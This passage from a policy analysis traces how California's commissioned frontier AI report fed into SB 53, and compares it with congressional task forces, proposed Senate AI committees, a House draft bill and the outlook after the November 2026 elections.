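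It also recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents, modelled partly on those for aviation and medicine. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The government would start with a narrow definition of an incident, so that trivial reports didn't hide important ones, and widen it later. Developers could report in confidence, and agencies could share anonymised lessons with the industry. The working group acknowledged that compliance might be poor, as it sometimes is even where reporting is compulsory.

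A law also has to say which companies it covers. The working group described four possible criteria: the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's abilities, and the model's effect on the public. It advised choosing the one that fits the law's purpose. For instance, a law meant to protect start-ups could exempt firms with few employees, while a law about hacking could apply to models that do well on hacking tests.

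### What went into SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

| Recommendation in the 2025 report | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish information about safety | Yes | Yes |
| The law protects whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Developers must report serious incidents | Yes, to the attorney general | Yes, to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days |
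| Users can report incidents too | No | Yes |
| Outsiders evaluate models | Yes, through annual audits | No audits, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| The law protects outsiders who test models | No | No |
| Thresholds fit the law's purpose | Based on computing power and training cost | Based on computing power, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |

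SB 53 follows the report closely on transparency and incident reporting. It is much weaker on verification because developers can largely decide whether an outsider checks their claims.

### Would the law have passed anyway?

Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025, before the draft report came out. At first, the bill covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety information and report incidents, and said they were based on the working group's recommendations. Newsom's office also credited the report when Newsom signed the bill.

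Most of what Wiener added had already been in SB 1047, so this sequence is weak evidence that the report was influential. SB 1047 had also proposed the CalCompute cluster a year before *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, although one online summary says the report informed the cluster's structure. The working group is more likely to have contributed the option for the public to report incidents.

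The legislature didn't need persuading either, since it had passed the tougher bill in 2024. Newsom did need persuading, but by 2025 he had other reasons to sign SB 53. Unlike the 2024 bill, it didn't require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and Anthropic had endorsed it. Several developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so the new duties would add little to their work.

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill in June 2025, days before the final California report came out, without commissioning a similar report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. New York lawmakers evidently didn't need an expert panel to support such a law, but California's law influenced the final version.

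California would probably have passed some law on frontier AI without the report, though perhaps later. The report's main effect was probably on Newsom, who could sign a bill based on advice he had commissioned without seeming to reverse his veto of SB 1047. The plan for a report had also helped him when he vetoed that bill, because he could promise to act on expert advice.

### What Congress did with its own advice

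Congress has heard from many experts on AI, but unlike California, it has never passed an AI law based on an expert report. Schumer's closed AI Insight Forums in 2023 included labour and civil rights leaders, but the first was best known for its technology executives, including Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. A 2024 report by Schumer's bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, said in November 2026 that there was "a perception that we haven’t done anything".

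The House set up an AI task force in February 2024. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader each appointed 12 representatives, according to DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force*. Its members were politicians who consulted experts, so nobody screened them the way the National Academies screens its committee members. But they came from 20 House committees, which gave them a better chance of getting bills passed than a panel of professors.

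The task force's December 2024 report made 66 findings and 89 recommendations. All 24 members also endorsed 14 bills. Some got through their committees, but none reached a vote of the full House, which Representative Don Beyer attributed to "strange but real reasons" in Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). By mid-2025 the new Congress had made no progress on them either, and Beyer blamed a fight over government funding and Trump's tax and spending bill. The task force's two leaders, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, later introduced a package of more than 20 proposals based on its work, according to MeriTalk's *Lieu, Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy*.

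The task force therefore influenced what its members proposed, but not what Congress enacted. Its advice was bipartisan and specific, and it came from legislators who could vote on it. A National Academies report would have faced the same lack of floor time and had fewer advocates in the House.

The April 2026 House roundtable was less ambitious. Lawmakers heard from AI executives, academics and businesses that use AI. The panelists AP named included Mark Beall, who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank that accepts money from technology companies. Atkinson told members that he didn't think AI would kill them but that the government should seriously fund safety research. The members' interests varied too. Eric Burlison, who opened the meeting, asked what congressional districts could do to attract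 AI firms. Such a meeting can help members understand AI, but the speakers didn't have to agree on anything, so members could quote whichever speaker they preferred.

### Proposals for a new committee or commission

In autumn 2026, several Democratic senators proposed a committee dedicated to AI. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on September 9, and Ben Ray Luján did the same on September 24. Luján argued that task forces and working groups help members learn but can't build expertise or carry out sustained oversight. Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers, as did the Center for American Progress in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. Others would prefer permanent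 experts. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) calls for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995.

Baird, a fellow at the same think tank, proposed a commission of legislators and outsiders that would report within six months. Baird's model for this timeline is a national security task force that the Markle Foundation convened in 2002. The task force published, within six months, a plan for sharing intelligence, and the September 11 commission later took up its recommendations. Baird ran the foundation, so the account is favourable, but it gives an example of an early report influencing a slower official one.

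| Proposal | Who would choose the members | Who would sit on it | Rule on company ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee | Senate party leaders, under the usual practice | Senators | None announced |
| Joint committee | Leaders of both chambers, under the usual practice | Senators and representatives | None announced |
| Baird's commission | Not specified | Legislators, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts | None stated |

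A committee of legislators would hear company staff only as witnesses, but its members could still own shares in AI companies or have accepted campaign money from them.

Baird's commission would raise the problem of company ties more directly. One of its four questions is what responsibilities AI developers should have and how the government should enforce them. Developers' representatives on the commission would help write the rules for their own employers, a conflict that would normally keep them off a National Academies committee. Congress could instead use them as witnesses and reviewers, and require every commissioner to publish their financial interests.

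The strictest proposal on company ties concerns the existing committees. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to choose chairs who refuse money from the technology industry's political action committees. The groups also wanted chairs who supported binding rules and opposed overriding stronger state laws, so their criteria would select for a policy position as well as for independence.

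### Do pending bills ask for a National Academies study?

None of the leading frontier AI bills seems to ask the National Academies for a study. The broadest is a bipartisan House draft of nearly 270 pages, which FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* described in June. The draft would give the Commerce Department's testing centre $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, and require large developers to report critical safety incidents. A study clause would be easy to miss in a bill that long, but the draft assigns its main review to GAO.

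Under the draft, GAO would evaluate how well federal agencies are adopting AI and identify laws that "unduly burden AI infrastructure". Neither task concerns the danger of frontier models. The wording directs GAO towards rules that are too strict and omits rules that are too weak. The draft would also have federal statistical agencies add questions about AI to their surveys. The Academies' committee on AI and work had asked for such data, but so had many others.

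Members of Congress would have to request independent advice on loss of control if they wanted it. The White House council's forthcoming report on AI risk is for the president. Because consensus studies take so long, Congress could commission a rapid consultation first and a full study afterwards.

### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Any AI law will probably need Trump's agreement or a lot of Republican support. Some Republican support is available, since Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

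The Associated Press reported that the leading proposals in early December were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. The last two closely resemble California's approach, and independent evaluation would go further than SB 53. Members of Congress may have taken these ideas from California, but researchers and companies had been discussing them for years. There was no agreement on whether a federal law should override state laws.

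It isn't clear whether Congress will create a new committee. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against one because it would reduce their power. Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing Senate committees "makes no sense". Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as leader on December 1, hasn't taken a position. The new House majority can create select committees through the rules it adopts in January, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

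House members have set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what went wrong, and then brief Congress. It could do this much faster than any expert panel. But after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, the best-informed contacts would probably work for the company responsible, and the caucus has announced no rules for disclosing their interests.
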